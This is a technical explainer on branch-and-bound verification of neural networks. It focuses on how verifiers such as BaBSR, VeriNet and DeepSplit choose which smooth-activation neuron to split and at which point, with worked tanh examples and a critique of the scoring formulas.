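# Choosing which smooth-activation neuron to split, and at what point, in neural network verification

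## What is decided when a verifier splits a smooth neuron?

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some region, whereas testing checks only the inputs that somebody tried. A verifier is a program that covers the whole region at once by calculating limits that the network's output cannot cross for any input in it.

Let C be the set of allowed inputs, and let h be the network with a last step added that turns its outputs into one number. The verifier has to prove

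h(x) > 0 for every x in C.

This form covers a wide range of properties. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) shows that extra layers can express any combination of linear inequalities on the outputs, joined by "and" and "or", as a single number of this kind. In the standard example, local robustness, a classifier labels an image x₀ correctly and an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. The allowed inputs form a box around x₀, and h(x) is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. If h is positive throughout the box, no such attack can change the label. For small colour photographs, *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) mostly sets ε to 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale.

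Finding the exact minimum of h is NP-complete even for simple networks, so verifiers look for a verified bound, a number they can prove lies below the minimum. If the bound is positive, the property holds. If it is negative, the property may be false, or the bound may be too loose.

### How a verifier gets its bound

A network alternates between linear steps, which compute weighted sums, and nonlinear activations. Each neuron receives a weighted sum z and outputs σ(z), where σ is the activation function. The verifier loses no precision in the linear steps, so its error comes from the activations. It handles this error in four stages.

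It first needs to know how far each neuron's input can range. The pre-activation interval [l, u] is a proven pair of limits:

l ≤ z ≤ u for every x in C.

These limits follow directly from the box for neurons in the first layer. The verifier treats a deeper neuron as the output of a smaller network and runs the remaining stages on that network.

Next comes the linear relaxation, which traps the activation between two straight lines on that interval:

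αz + β ≤ σ(z) ≤ γz + δ for every z in [l, u].

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, showed how to bound sigmoid and tanh between two lines. Both functions are convex below zero and concave above it. If the input interval lies above zero, the lower line is the chord joining the ends of the curve, and the upper line is a tangent at any point in the interval. If the interval lies below zero, the roles swap. If it straddles zero, the upper line passes through the left end of the curve and is tangent to it at a point right of zero, while the lower line passes through the right end and is tangent at a point left of zero.

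Bound propagation then carries these lines backwards through the network. At the output, h is a weighted sum of the last activations plus a constant. Wherever an activation has a positive weight the verifier substitutes its lower line, and wherever the weight is negative it substitutes the upper one. What remains is linear in the layer before, and the verifier repeats the substitution until only the input is left:

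h(x) ≥ A·x + c.

Last, the verifier concretizes this expression, that is, it takes the worst value over the box. A linear function reaches its minimum over a box at a corner, so no search is necessary:

A·x + c ≥ A·x₀ − ε‖A‖₁ + c,

where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of A. The whole procedure is cheap. In 2018 Zhang and colleagues could already certify a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

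A tiny network shows what gets lost on the way. It adapts a running example from Bunel and colleagues, with tanh in place of their ReLU. Two inputs range over [−2, 2], z is their sum, and

h(x) = 0.5 − tanh(z) − tanh(−z).

Since tanh(−z) equals −tanh(z), the two neurons cancel and h is 0.5 everywhere. But the verifier relaxes each neuron separately. Both have the interval [−4, 4], and their upper lines are roughly 0.41 + 0.35z and 0.41 − 0.35z. The sloping parts cancel but the constants remain, so the verified bound is −0.32 and the proof fails, even though the property holds by a wide margin.

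### The branch-and-bound loop

Branch-and-bound is the standard remedy. The verifier cuts the problem into pieces on which the relaxation is tighter, and proves each piece separately. It keeps a pool of unproven subproblems, which at the start holds only the original problem, and repeats these steps:

1. Take a subproblem from the pool.
2. Choose a neuron. Call its pre-activation interval [l, u].
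3. Choose a branching point p between l and u.
4. Make two copies of the subproblem, one with the interval [l, p] and one with [p, u], and compute a verified bound for each.
5. Discard every copy whose bound is positive, and put the others back in the pool.

Every allowed input puts z on one side of p or the other, so the two copies together cover everything the parent covered. Once the pool is empty, the verifier has proved the property. If the verifier finds an actual input with negative h, the property is false and the search stops. If neither happens before the time limit, which Shi and colleagues set at 300 seconds in most of their experiments, the search ends without an answer.

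In step 4, the verifier also has to handle the split constraint and decide whether to recompute other neurons' intervals. The shorter interval gives the split neuron tighter lines, but plain bound propagation treats each neuron separately, so it does not use the fact that the first copy excludes inputs with z above p. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe the usual fix, β-CROWN, which gives each such constraint a multiplier inside the bound propagation and tunes the multipliers to raise the bound. The verifier can also recompute the intervals of the other neurons after a split. Bunel and colleagues found that this tightens the relaxation but can take more computation than it saves, depending on the problem. Shi and colleagues update only the split neuron's interval.

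Recomputing helps in the tiny network. Suppose the verifier splits z at zero. On the upper part, the first neuron has the interval [0, 4] and the second has [−4, 0]. With each tangent drawn parallel to the matching chord, the bound rises from −0.32 to −0.04, which is still negative, so the verifier has to split again. Splitting [0, 4] at 2 gives bounds of 0.22 and 0.49. Both are positive, so both pieces are verified. The part below zero is a mirror image, so the proof ends with four subproblems.

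### Why a smooth neuron is never finished

A ReLU neuron would never need that second cut. ReLU outputs max(0, z). If its input interval does not cross zero, the neuron is stable. The function is linear there, either 0 or z, so both lines coincide with it and the relaxation adds no error. If the interval crosses zero, the relaxation has to span the corner. On [−1, 2], for instance, the upper line passes 2/3 above the corner. A cut at zero removes this error completely because each part is linear, and the verifier never has to split that neuron again in either subproblem. A cut at 0.5 would leave the corner inside the left part, which is why verifiers always cut a ReLU at zero.

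This makes the search finite. A network with N ReLUs has at most 2^N patterns of active and inactive neurons, and once the pattern is fixed, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant (*Learning to Split*, 2025). That maximum is enormous for any useful network, but in practice many neurons become stable without being split, because splits elsewhere in the network tighten their intervals.

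Sigmoid, tanh and GELU (a smooth activation similar to ReLU) are not linear on any interval of positive width. A neuron with such an activation is never stable on such an interval, so it remains a candidate for splitting however many times the verifier has split it. This may be why most work on branching is about ReLU. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) still describes splitting as typical for piecewise-linear neurons, but notes that it has also worked for general activations.

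What a split of a smooth neuron buys is a smaller error, and on short intervals one can work out how much smaller. Take an interval of width w with midpoint m, on which the curve bends only one way. Put the chord on one side of the curve and the tangent at m on the other. A Taylor expansion gives the heights of the two ends of the curve:

σ(m ± w/2) ≈ σ(m) ± σ′(m)·w/2 + σ″(m)·w²/8.

The chord's height at m is the average of the two ends. The terms in σ′ cancel in that average, so the chord misses the curve at m by about |σ″(m)|w²/8. The tangent touches the curve at m and runs nearly parallel to the chord. The distance between the two lines is therefore about

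|σ″|w²/8

along the whole interval. Halving the interval cuts the distance to about a quarter, and n equal pieces cut it to about 1/n² of what it was.

For tanh on [0.5, 1.5], the formula predicts a distance of 0.080, and the actual distance at the midpoint is 0.078. Cutting at 1 gives two halves with distances of 0.023 and 0.015, which average about a quarter of the original. Further cuts would never reduce the distance to zero.

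The rule is local, though, and splitting helps less on the wide intervals that may occur at the start of a hard proof. In the tiny network, the first bound fell short of the true value by 0.82, and cutting [−4, 4] at zero reduced the shortfall only to 0.54. The next cut shows that two parts of equal width can have very unequal errors, as the formula also implies. The shortfall was still 0.28 on [0, 2] but about 0.015 on [2, 4], because tanh is almost flat beyond 2 and σ″ is close to zero there.

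Splitting the same neuron repeatedly also helps less each time. The first halving removes about three quarters of the neuron's error. Halving both parts again takes two splits and removes three quarters of the remaining quarter. At some point, which depends on the network, it becomes better to split a neuron that the verifier has not split yet. The error only has to shrink until the verified bound is positive, so a property that holds by a wide margin can be verified with much of the error remaining.

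### Which neuron, and which point

On each pass through the loop, then, the verifier makes two decisions. With ReLU the second is trivial and the first concerns a list that gets shorter down every branch. With smooth activations both stay open for the whole search. (When the network has only a few inputs, the verifier can cut the input box instead, which Bunel and colleagues found highly effective on small problems and inadequate for large networks.)

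Choosing a neuron is hard because a loose relaxation does not always weaken the verified bound much. In bound propagation, a neuron's relaxation error is multiplied by the neuron's weight at that stage before it enters the bound. A wide gap therefore does little harm when the weight is near zero, but even a narrow gap may block the proof when the weight is large. The verifier could compute the new bound for every possible split, but with hundreds of neurons this would take far too long for the benefit of a single split. Instead, it ranks the neurons by a branching score, a quick estimate of how much each split would improve the bound.

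The midpoint is the obvious default split point, but the uneven curvature of tanh suggests that it may not be the best one.

A bad splitting decision increases the number of subproblems the verifier has to solve. According to *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022), an ideal splitting procedure would minimize the total time spent computing bounds, and the number of subproblems is often a good proxy for that time. Each split turns one subproblem into two, so it must improve the bounds enough to make up for the added work. Suppose the verified bound is −1. If each split raises it by 0.3 in both subproblems, every branch is proven after four levels, with 16 subproblems at the bottom. If each split raises it by only 0.15, the proof takes seven levels and ends with 128 subproblems, eight times as many.

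A split that gains nothing doubles the remaining work, because both subproblems are as hard as the parent. Ten such splits in a row along every branch leave 1,024 subproblems, each as hard as the original. For this reason, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) say in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* that poor splits do the most damage at the top of the search tree. When the property is true, solving the subproblems in a better order doesn't help, because the verifier has to prove all of them.

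A split of a smooth neuron can also be wasted if p lies very close to l or u, because one of the two subproblems is then nearly identical to the parent. The verifier has an extra subproblem to solve and gains almost nothing. Even a badly chosen ReLU split permanently removes one neuron from the list of those that can still be split, but a smooth neuron stays on that list after a bad split.

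## How are ReLU neurons scored, and what does that score assume?

The usual branching score for ReLU neurons is BaBSR, which Bunel and colleagues published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2020. The name stands for branch-and-bound with "smart ReLU" branching and strictly refers to their whole verifier, but people also use it for the score alone. Davis and colleagues describe a later method, filtered smart branching, that uses BaBSR scores to shortlist neurons.

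The score is a substitute for trying every split, and it takes less computation. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) calls trying every split full strong branching, a term from integer programming. The larger digit-recognition network in the experiments of Bunel and colleagues has 4,804 ReLUs, so choosing one split this way could take up to 9,608 bound computations, two for each neuron.

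Bunel and colleagues did something close to this for cutting the input box, where there may be only a few candidates. For each input, they bounded both halves with a fast method that Wong and Kolter published in 2018, then cut the input whose worse half had the highest bound. BaBSR applies the same idea to neurons, but it estimates the change in the Wong–Kolter bound instead of computing it.

### The formula

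Suppose bound propagation has worked backwards from the output of the network as far as one ReLU neuron:

h(x) ≥ a·max(0, z) + (terms from the rest of the network).

The score needs these quantities:

- l and u, the ends of the neuron's pre-activation interval, with l < 0 < u;
- a, the coefficient that multiplies the neuron's output in the bound;
- b, the neuron's bias, which is the constant in its weighted sum z;
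- s = u/(u − l), the slope of both relaxation lines;
- t = −ul/(u − l), the intercept of the upper line, meaning its height at z = 0;
- r = max(0, −a), which is the size of a when a is negative and zero otherwise.

Wong and Kolter draw the lower line through the origin, parallel to the upper one, so both have slope s. As usual, bound propagation uses the upper line, s·z + t, when a is negative and the lower line, s·z, when a is positive.

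Now z is itself b plus a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. BaBSR ignores the weighted sum and keeps only the constants. Before the split, the neuron contributes

a·s·b − r·t

to the constant part of the bound. After a cut at zero, the neuron outputs 0 in the left subproblem, so it contributes nothing. In the right subproblem it outputs z, so it contributes a·b. Subtracting the old contribution from each new one gives two estimated gains:

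left gain = r·t − a·s·b

right gain = r·t + a·(1 − s)·b.

The score is the smaller of the two, in absolute value:

score = | r·t + min(−a·s·b, a·(1 − s)·b) |.

This formula comes from Bunel and colleagues, who write it in terms of −a rather than a. The verifier splits the neuron with the largest score.

For a neuron with the interval [−1, 2], coefficient −1.5 and bias 0.3, s and t are both 2/3 and r is 1.5. The estimated gains are 1.3 on the left and 0.85 on the right, so the score is the smaller of the two, 0.85.

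Scoring a split by the smaller of its two gains makes sense because the verifier has to prove both subproblems. A split that gains 0.9 on one side and nothing on the other leaves a subproblem as hard as the parent, so a split that gains 0.4 on both sides may well be better. Bunel and colleagues mention the larger gain and the product of the two gains as alternatives.

De Palma and colleagues print the same score with the signs inside the absolute value reversed, so the minimum appears as a maximum. For their own method, they replace this maximum with a minimum and say that the change favours splits that help both subproblems. But once the signs are accounted for, BaBSR already uses the smaller gain and the modified score uses the larger, which is the opposite of what they describe.

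The absolute value can also make a predicted loss count in a neuron's favour. One of the two terms inside the minimum is never positive, so the estimated gain can be negative. If the neuron in the example had a coefficient of +1.5, r would be zero, the smaller gain would be −0.3, and the score would be +0.3.

### Why one backward pass is enough

The interval and the bias are known before scoring starts. The only other value needed is a, the neuron's coefficient, which bound propagation computes for every neuron as it works from the output back to the input. It multiplies the coefficient by s at each unstable ReLU and by the weights at each linear layer. De Palma and colleagues compare this to the gradient computation used in training. One pass supplies every a in the network, and each score then takes a few multiplications.

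This is possible because BaBSR ignores the further effects of a split. Splitting a neuron changes its slope from s to 0 or 1, which changes the coefficients in all the layers before it, and through them the rest of the bound. Including these changes would take two more backward passes, full or partial, for each candidate. Bunel and colleagues leave them out because they observed on their data sets, but did not prove, that the two constant terms usually dominate the improvement when the weights and biases in each layer are of similar size.

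BaBSR's shortcut of dropping the weighted sum is the same as setting all of the previous layer's outputs to zero, which makes z equal to b. BaBSR therefore compares the old lines with the new ones at a single point, z = b. This is a fairly natural point to use in a ReLU network, since ReLUs often output zero.

The shortcut can still miss an error. With a coefficient of +1.5 and a bias of zero, the neuron on [−1, 2] would score zero, even though its lower line is 2/3 below the ReLU at both ends. A split would remove this error, but all of the benefit is in terms that the score leaves out.

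The score also depends on a particular way of bounding the network. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* notes that a verifier with tighter constraints may gain most from different splits. The paper's score for a neuron adds up how strongly the bound depends on each constraint involving that neuron. In tests on two residual networks, this score reduced the number of subproblems by a further one to two orders of magnitude compared with BaBSR, for about 75% of the properties on one network and all of them on the other.

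Still, a rough score can be good enough. De Palma and colleagues report that BaBSR clearly outperforms the more careful input-splitting method on larger networks. Bunel and colleagues accept that their verifier may need many more splits so that each one takes little computation, and they often found this tradeoff worthwhile.

### The backup score

When every score is close to zero, the ranking means little. Bunel and colleagues suggest then switching to another strategy, such as a random choice that favours layers with few zero weights. They had noticed that splits in the sparsest convolutional layer often barely improve the bound, so when that layer is large, BaBSR leaves it out until the other scores are small.

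De Palma and colleagues give a definite rule instead. If the largest BaBSR score is below a threshold, the verifier ranks the neurons by

backup score = r·t.

They present this as part of BaBSR, although Bunel and colleagues describe only the random choice (the two papers share several authors). The backup score is the intercept of the upper line multiplied by that line's weight in the bound. For a ReLU, the intercept is also the largest gap between the upper line and the function, because the gap is largest at the corner.

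The backup score helps when the terms in the main score cancel. If the neuron on [−1, 2] again has a coefficient of −1.5, but a bias of 2, then r·t is 1 and the bias term on the right is −1, so the BaBSR score is zero. The backup score is 1, which correctly indicates that the upper line loosens the bound considerably. The backup score cannot help when a is positive, because r is then zero.

### What holds only for ReLU

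Neither score includes a branching point. The two cases in the formula, "outputs 0" and "outputs z", are the two sides of zero, so a neuron whose interval does not cross zero gets a score of 0. That is right for a ReLU, which is stable on such an interval. But tanh on [0.5, 1.5] would also get a score of 0, even though its bounding lines are 0.078 apart at the midpoint, and so would sigmoid and GELU on any interval to one side of zero. Even when the interval crosses zero, zero can be a poor branching point. Splitting [−0.1, 4] there leaves a right-hand subproblem that is almost the same as the parent. A smooth neuron therefore has to be scored together with a branching point.

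The formula also assumes that a split removes all of the neuron's error. The new contributions, 0 and a·b, are exact for a ReLU, but a smooth activation still has some error on each part. In the tiny network with two tanh neurons, a score based on this assumption would predict a gain of 0.82 from the first split, but the actual gain was 0.28. Sigmoid has the same problem, since it is tanh shifted and rescaled.

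GELU is closest to ReLU because it is nearly linear far from zero. However, its chord on [−1, 2] differs from the curve by up to 0.57, and after a split at zero, the chord on [0, 2] still differs by up to about 0.15. The share of the error that remains after a split depends on the interval and the activation, so the score overestimates the benefit of splitting more for some neurons than for others, which can change their ranking.

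The last assumption, that the intercept measures the error, fails worse than the others for smooth activations. The intercept is the height of a line at z = 0. An unstable ReLU outputs zero there, so the whole height is error. For a smooth activation, z = 0 may lie outside the interval. The table gives the intercept of the upper line and the actual distance between the two lines. Where the interval does not cross zero, each tangent is parallel to its chord.

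| Activation and interval | Intercept of the upper line | Distance between the lines |
|---|---|---|
| tanh on [−4, 4] | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| tanh on [2, 4] | 0.94 | 0.015 |
| GELU on [1, 3] | −0.20 | 0.036 |

If both tanh neurons had the same negative coefficient, the backup score would rank the second above the first, although the second's relaxation is already almost exact. For the GELU neuron, the estimated error would be negative. Sigmoid has a further problem. It equals 0.5 at zero, so on a very short interval around zero both of its bounding lines have an intercept of about 0.5, however small the gap between them.

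### Carrying the score over to smooth activations

Bunel and colleagues left sigmoid and tanh out of their study, but noted that branch-and-bound would work for any network with a suitable bounding method. De Palma and colleagues sketched how to adapt the scores to other activations. They consider splitting worthwhile when the relaxed regions of the parts together cover strictly less than the relaxed region of the whole interval. The verifier would then use the activation's own bounding lines in the two scores. For sigmoid and tanh, they suggest the lines of Zhang and colleagues. A split that meets this condition tightens the relaxation, but the condition doesn't determine how much the bound will improve or where to cut.

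Shi and colleagues built a working version as a baseline for their own verifier, GenBaB. For each neuron, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Cut the pre-activation interval at its midpoint.
2. Draw new relaxation lines for the activation on each half.
3. Start from the linear bound already stored at the activation's output, and substitute the new lines.
4. Continue back through one linear layer, to the node just before the split neuron, and stop.
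5. Drop the coefficients on that node's outputs and keep the constant as the estimated bound for that half.

Step 3 can reuse the stored bound because their verifier updates only the split neuron's interval and leaves everything between that neuron's activation and the network's output unchanged.

This repairs two of the three faults. The branching point is now free to be anywhere in the interval, even though the baseline always uses the midpoint, and the new lines carry whatever error remains after the split. Up to terms that do not change, the constant for each half is

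a·(slope·b + intercept),

where the slope and intercept belong to the upper line on that half if a is negative, and to the lower line if a is positive. For a ReLU cut at zero, with the Wong–Kolter lines as the starting point, the changes in this constant are exactly the two gains in the BaBSR formula.

The baseline therefore still compares lines only at z = b, and that point is harder to justify in a smooth network. A sigmoid's output is always above 0, so a previous layer of sigmoids can never produce the all-zero output that z = b represents. For example, if a neuron receives 100 sigmoid outputs, each between 0.4 and 0.6, with weights of 0.1 and a bias of −5, its pre-activation interval is [−1, 1]. The baseline compares its lines at −5, where they need not bound the activation. With tanh, the all-zero output is at least possible, since tanh ranges from −1 to 1. Even then, unless b falls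 exactly on the cut, it lies in at most one of the two halves, so the score uses the other half's line outside the range where it is valid.

Shi and colleagues consider this approximation too aggressive for general activations. Their score keeps the linear terms and propagates them back to the input.

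## How did the first verifiers for sigmoid and tanh networks choose their splits?

Other verifiers had been refining sigmoid and tanh neurons for more than a decade when Shi and colleagues adapted BaBSR. Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella published an early method in 2010. It replaces the network with an abstraction, a simpler model whose outputs include everything the real network can produce, and uses an off-the-shelf solver, HySAT, to check whether the abstraction satisfies the property. If it does, so does the network. Otherwise, HySAT returns an input on which the abstraction violates the property. If the real network satisfies the property on that input, the counterexample is spurious, and the method tightens the abstraction and tries again.

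The spurious counterexample triggers the refinement, but according to the blog post *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016), a single abstraction parameter sets how much to refine, regardless of which counterexample was found. The method therefore has no branching score and does not search for a good split point. This was practical in the case study, where a network with three hidden neurons predicted the position of a robot arm from its six joint angles.

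Henriksen and Lomuscio say in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* (2020) that the method did not scale to large networks. Their own verifier, VeriNet, handles thousands of S-shaped neurons and has explicit rules for choosing which neuron to split and at what point. Henriksen (2019) had introduced VeriNet and both rules in a master's thesis with the same title as the paper.

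### The error matrix

The bound propagation described so far runs backwards from the output. VeriNet works forwards from the input, and it stores two things for every neuron:

- a linear function q(x), which gives the neuron's input z if every earlier neuron sits exactly on its lower line;
- a row of numbers, one for each earlier neuron, which records how far z would move if that neuron sat on its upper line instead.

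The rows together form the error matrix. They also supply the pre-activation interval:

l = (minimum of q over the allowed inputs) + (sum of the negative entries)

u = (maximum of q over the allowed inputs) + (sum of the positive entries).

To get from one layer to the next, VeriNet does the following:

1. Compute [l, u] for each neuron and draw its two lines.
2. Pass q(x) through the lower line, and multiply the neuron's row by that line's slope.
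3. Add a new column for the neuron's own error d, the largest vertical distance between its two lines on [l, u].
4. Multiply everything by the weights of the next layer.

Suppose neuron A has an error of 0.8 and feeds neuron B with weight 2, so A's entry at B's input is 1.6. If B's lower line has slope 0.25, A's entry shrinks to 0.4. If B feeds the output h with weight −3, A's entry in the output row is −1.2. If B's own error is 0.1, its entry in that row is −0.3. A's relaxation can therefore lower the verified bound by 1.2, four times as much as B's 0.3. If A reaches the output by several paths, its entry is the sum of their signed contributions.

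In the tiny network with two tanh neurons, q is constant at 1.32 and each neuron has an entry of −0.82. The verified bound is 1.32 − 0.82 − 0.82 = −0.32, the same as before.

VeriNet's matrix uses the distance between the two lines that bound a neuron's activation, whereas BaBSR uses the intercept of the upper line. A neuron whose relaxation is almost exact therefore gets a small entry, which avoids one of BaBSR's faults on smooth activations.

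### The splitting score

VeriNet verifies local robustness and keeps a separate output row for each class. Let c be the correct class, and let T be the set of other classes that could still win, meaning that their upper bound exceeds the lower bound of c. Write E(c, n) for the entry of neuron n in the row of class c. The score in the 2020 paper is

score(n) = |T| · |min(E(c, n), 0)| + Σ max(E(t, n), 0), summed over t in T,

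where |T| is the number of classes in T. The first term is the amount by which neuron n pulls down the lower bound of the correct class. It counts |T| times because raising that bound helps against every remaining competitor at once. The second term is the amount by which the neuron pushes up the competitors' upper bounds. With two competitors and entries of −0.3 for the correct class, 0.2 for one competitor and −0.1 for the other, the score is 2 × 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8. VeriNet splits the neuron with the highest score, whatever layer it is in. For a property written as h(x) > 0, the same idea reduces to the size of the neuron's negative entry in the output row.

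The thesis describes the same score but prints its formula with the minimum and maximum swapped. As printed, the formula would give higher scores to neurons whose errors do no harm. The surrounding text matches the 2020 formula, since it describes removing negative errors from the correct class and positive errors from the others.

The score takes almost no extra computation, because the verifier needs the matrix for its bounds anyway. The older verifier Neurify, on which VeriNet builds, ranks neurons by a gradient that requires a separate backward pass. Henriksen did not see very significant differences in performance between the two rankings, so the score's main advantage is simplicity.

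The thesis also names two effects that the score leaves out. Splitting an early neuron tightens the intervals, and therefore the relaxations, of later neurons, so the score undervalues early layers. A split in a late layer takes less computation, because VeriNet only has to recompute the layers after it. Henriksen suggests that the two omissions may partly cancel.

Scoring the classes separately is another weakness. VeriNet bounds the difference between class t and class c, and a neuron's effect on that difference is E(t, n) − E(c, n). If both entries are 0.5, the neuron shifts both classes equally and doesn't hurt the proof, but the score still counts 0.5 against it.

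For smooth activations, the most important omission is the branching point. The score is the neuron's current error propagated to the output, so, like BaBSR, it doesn't account for the error that remains after the split.

### The lines of least area

A verifier can relax tanh or sigmoid with many different pairs of lines, and the error matrix depends on the pair it uses. Henriksen and Lomuscio choose the upper line that minimizes the area between it and the curve on [l, u]. They prove that this line is always one of three candidates, which VeriNet tries in order.

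The chord is the line joining the two ends of the curve. If it stays above the curve, no other upper line is better, because every valid upper line must lie on or above both ends. The chord stays above the curve exactly when its slope is at most σ′(u).

**The tangent at the midpoint.** If the chord fails, VeriNet tries the tangent at

(u² − l²) / (2(u − l)),

which simplifies to (l + u)/2. The paper finds this point by differentiating the area, but there is a shorter argument. The area under a straight line equals the width of the interval times the line's height at the midpoint. No valid upper line can be lower than the curve there, and this tangent touches it. The tangent is valid if, at l, it is not below the curve.

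**The tangent through the lower end.** If both fail, the best line passes through the left end of the curve and touches it at a point t further right, where

(σ(t) − σ(l)) / (t − l) = σ′(t).

This equation has no closed-form solution, so VeriNet approximates t. It starts at u, measures the slope of the line from the left end to the current point, and moves to the positive point where the curve has that slope. Each step brings the point closer to t without passing it, so the tangent is valid wherever the process stops. For tanh on [−4, 4], the point moves from 4 to 1.32 to 1.115, and the exact value of t is 1.111. The thesis implementation takes at most two steps.

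All three cases occur for tanh on intervals that cross zero:

| Interval | Case | Upper line |
|---|---|---|
| [−4, 0.5] | chord | 0.30 + 0.32z |
| [−0.5, 2] | tangent at the midpoint, 0.75 | 0.19 + 0.60z |
| [−4, 4] | tangent through the lower end | 0.41 + 0.35z |

The lower line follows the mirror image of these rules. It is the chord if the chord's slope is at most σ′(l). Otherwise, it is the tangent at the midpoint if that tangent is not above the curve at u, and the tangent through the upper end if it is.

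Zhang and colleagues' rule for intervals that cross zero also uses the third kind of line on [−0.5, 2]. The area between this line and the curve is 0.59, compared with 0.38 for the tangent at the midpoint.

However, the pair of lines with the smallest area between them does not always give the smallest error in VeriNet's matrix. The matrix stores only the largest distance between the two lines, which in effect treats them as parallel. For tanh on [2, 4], the chord and the midpoint tangent are up to 0.021 apart. A tangent parallel to the chord encloses slightly more area but stays within 0.015 of the chord. Henriksen acknowledges that parallel lines might work better with this method.

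### The branching point

For a ReLU, VeriNet cuts at zero. For an S-shaped activation it chooses the point p that satisfies

σ(p) = (σ(l) + σ(u)) / 2.

The 2020 paper calls this "the midpoint", meaning the midpoint of the neuron's outputs. The corresponding input can be far from the midpoint of [l, u]. For tanh on [−0.1, 4], the interval's midpoint is 1.95, while VeriNet splits at about 0.48. The two points are the same when the interval is symmetric around zero.

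The rule gives each subproblem half of the neuron's output range, which moves p towards the steep part of the curve and away from the flat tails. Neither the paper nor the thesis gives a reason for the rule or compares it with another.

Equal output ranges do not guarantee equal relaxation errors. In the tiny network, the second cut divided [0, 4] at 2 and gave shortfalls of 0.28 on the left and 0.015 on the right. VeriNet's rule would cut at 0.55. With the same parallel tangents, the shortfalls would be 0.02 on the left and 0.27 on the right, so the larger shortfall would switch sides but barely shrink. A cut near 1.1 would be much better than either, with a shortfall of about 0.10 on each side.

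### What the experiments tested

Henriksen and Lomuscio tested VeriNet on one sigmoid and one tanh network, each with 3,000 hidden neurons, trained to recognise handwritten digits. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and the perturbation ε went up to 0.03. They found no other verifier that refined sigmoid or tanh neurons and could handle networks of this size, so they compared VeriNet with DeepPoly, which bounds the network once and never splits. With a limit of one hour per image, VeriNet verified significantly more images than DeepPoly. Part of the difference may arise because only DeepPoly's bounds allow for floating-point error.

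The paper attributes most of the improvement to the new lines, and the thesis tests this directly. With branching switched off and ε at 0.03, VeriNet verified 95 of 97 images with its own sigmoid lines and 23 with simpler lines from earlier work. Its own lines added about a hundredth of a second per image. This is strong evidence for the new lines, but with them splitting could make a difference on at most two images, so comparing scores or branching points would need harder problems.

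The evidence for the score comes from ReLU networks. VeriNet solved most of the true properties that required branching about ten times faster than Neurify, which splits all the neurons in one layer before it moves to the next. On a convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs, with pixels changing by up to 5 brightness steps, VeriNet verified 42 of 50 images and Neurify 37. But Neurify never split that network's convolutional layers, so the result mainly shows the benefit of being able to split in any layer. Henriksen also cautions that the effect of the splitting strategy is hard to separate from other differences between the two programs, though he noticed during development that small changes to the branching rule could change performance considerably.

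### DeepSplit and the indirect effect

In 2021, Henriksen and Lomuscio's *DEEPSPLIT* addressed the score's failure to account for a split's effect on later relaxations. They distinguish three effects of a split. The direct effect is that the neuron's own error disappears from the output row. The indirect effect is that later neurons get shorter intervals and therefore tighter lines. The propagation effect is that the bounds now pass through the function itself instead of its lower line. DeepSplit scores the first two and omits the third, which seemed to matter little in their tests on ReLU networks.

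To estimate the indirect effect of splitting neuron A, DeepSplit looks at each later neuron B, with interval [l, u], and at A's entry e in B's row of the error matrix. Removing a positive e lowers u, and removing a negative e raises l. If the bound moved all the way to zero, B would be stable and its error would vanish. The estimated share of B's error that the split removes is therefore

share = e/u if e is positive, and e/l if e is negative.

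The full score is

score(A) = direct score(A) + Σ share(A, B) · score(B), summed over all later neurons B.

DeepSplit computes the scores from the last hidden layer backwards, so each score(B) already includes B's indirect effects. If B has the interval [−1, 2] and a score of 0.9, and A's entry at B is −0.5, the share is one half and A's score increases by 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. A neuron with a small direct score can therefore rank high if it loosens the bounds of many influential neurons in later layers.

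In a test on a digit-recognition network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, DeepSplit solved the same 75 problems with either version of the score. Including the indirect effect reduced the average number of branches from 174,040 to 8,643 and the total time from 430 seconds to 32.

All of this applies only to ReLU networks, and Henriksen and Lomuscio name sigmoid and tanh as future work. The formula for the share does not work for tanh, because a tanh neuron does not become exact when one end of its interval reaches zero. On [1, 3], an entry of −0.5 would give a share of −0.5, as if tightening the neuron's interval made its relaxation worse. The general idea still applies, since a smooth neuron's error also shrinks with its interval, but the rate at which it shrinks has to be estimated differently.

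### Refining where a counterexample cheats

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) also used spurious counterexamples in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, but to decide where to refine. They wanted to verify classifiers against changes such as fog or blur, which a second network generates. Image generators usually end in a layer of sigmoids, one for each output value, which means 784 sigmoids for the digit images and 3,072 for the small colour photographs.

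The method first bounds each sigmoid between two straight lines and passes the relaxed problem to Marabou, a verifier that handles piecewise-linear functions exactly. Any counterexample Marabou finds includes an input p and an output q for every sigmoid neuron. In the real network q must equal σ(p), but in the relaxed one q can be anywhere between the two lines. If q differs from σ(p) at a neuron, the counterexample uses an output that the real neuron would not produce for that input.

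Those neurons are the candidates for refinement. For each one it refines, the method adds a bound made of two straight pieces that meet on the curve at p. The branching point is thus the neuron's input value in the counterexample.

For example, a counterexample might give a tanh neuron with input range [0, 4] the input p = 1 and the output q = 0.5. The true output is 0.76, but the relaxation allows this point because its lower line has a height of only 0.25 there. The refinement adds a lower bound that runs from the left end of the curve to (1, 0.76) and then to the right end, which excludes the point. It adds no upper bound because the counterexample lies below the curve, whereas a split at 1 would redraw both the upper and the lower line on each side. Marabou decides later whether to consider the two pieces of the new bound separately.

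One such bound is enough to rule out the counterexample, but other counterexamples may remain, so the method refines several neurons at a time. It adds at most 30 bounds in the first round, and the limit doubles each round. Within this limit, the published algorithm goes through the sigmoids one by one without ranking them by their effect on the output, so it can add bounds to neurons that have little effect. It also doesn't keep p away from the ends of the interval, where a new bound may remove little besides the counterexample itself.

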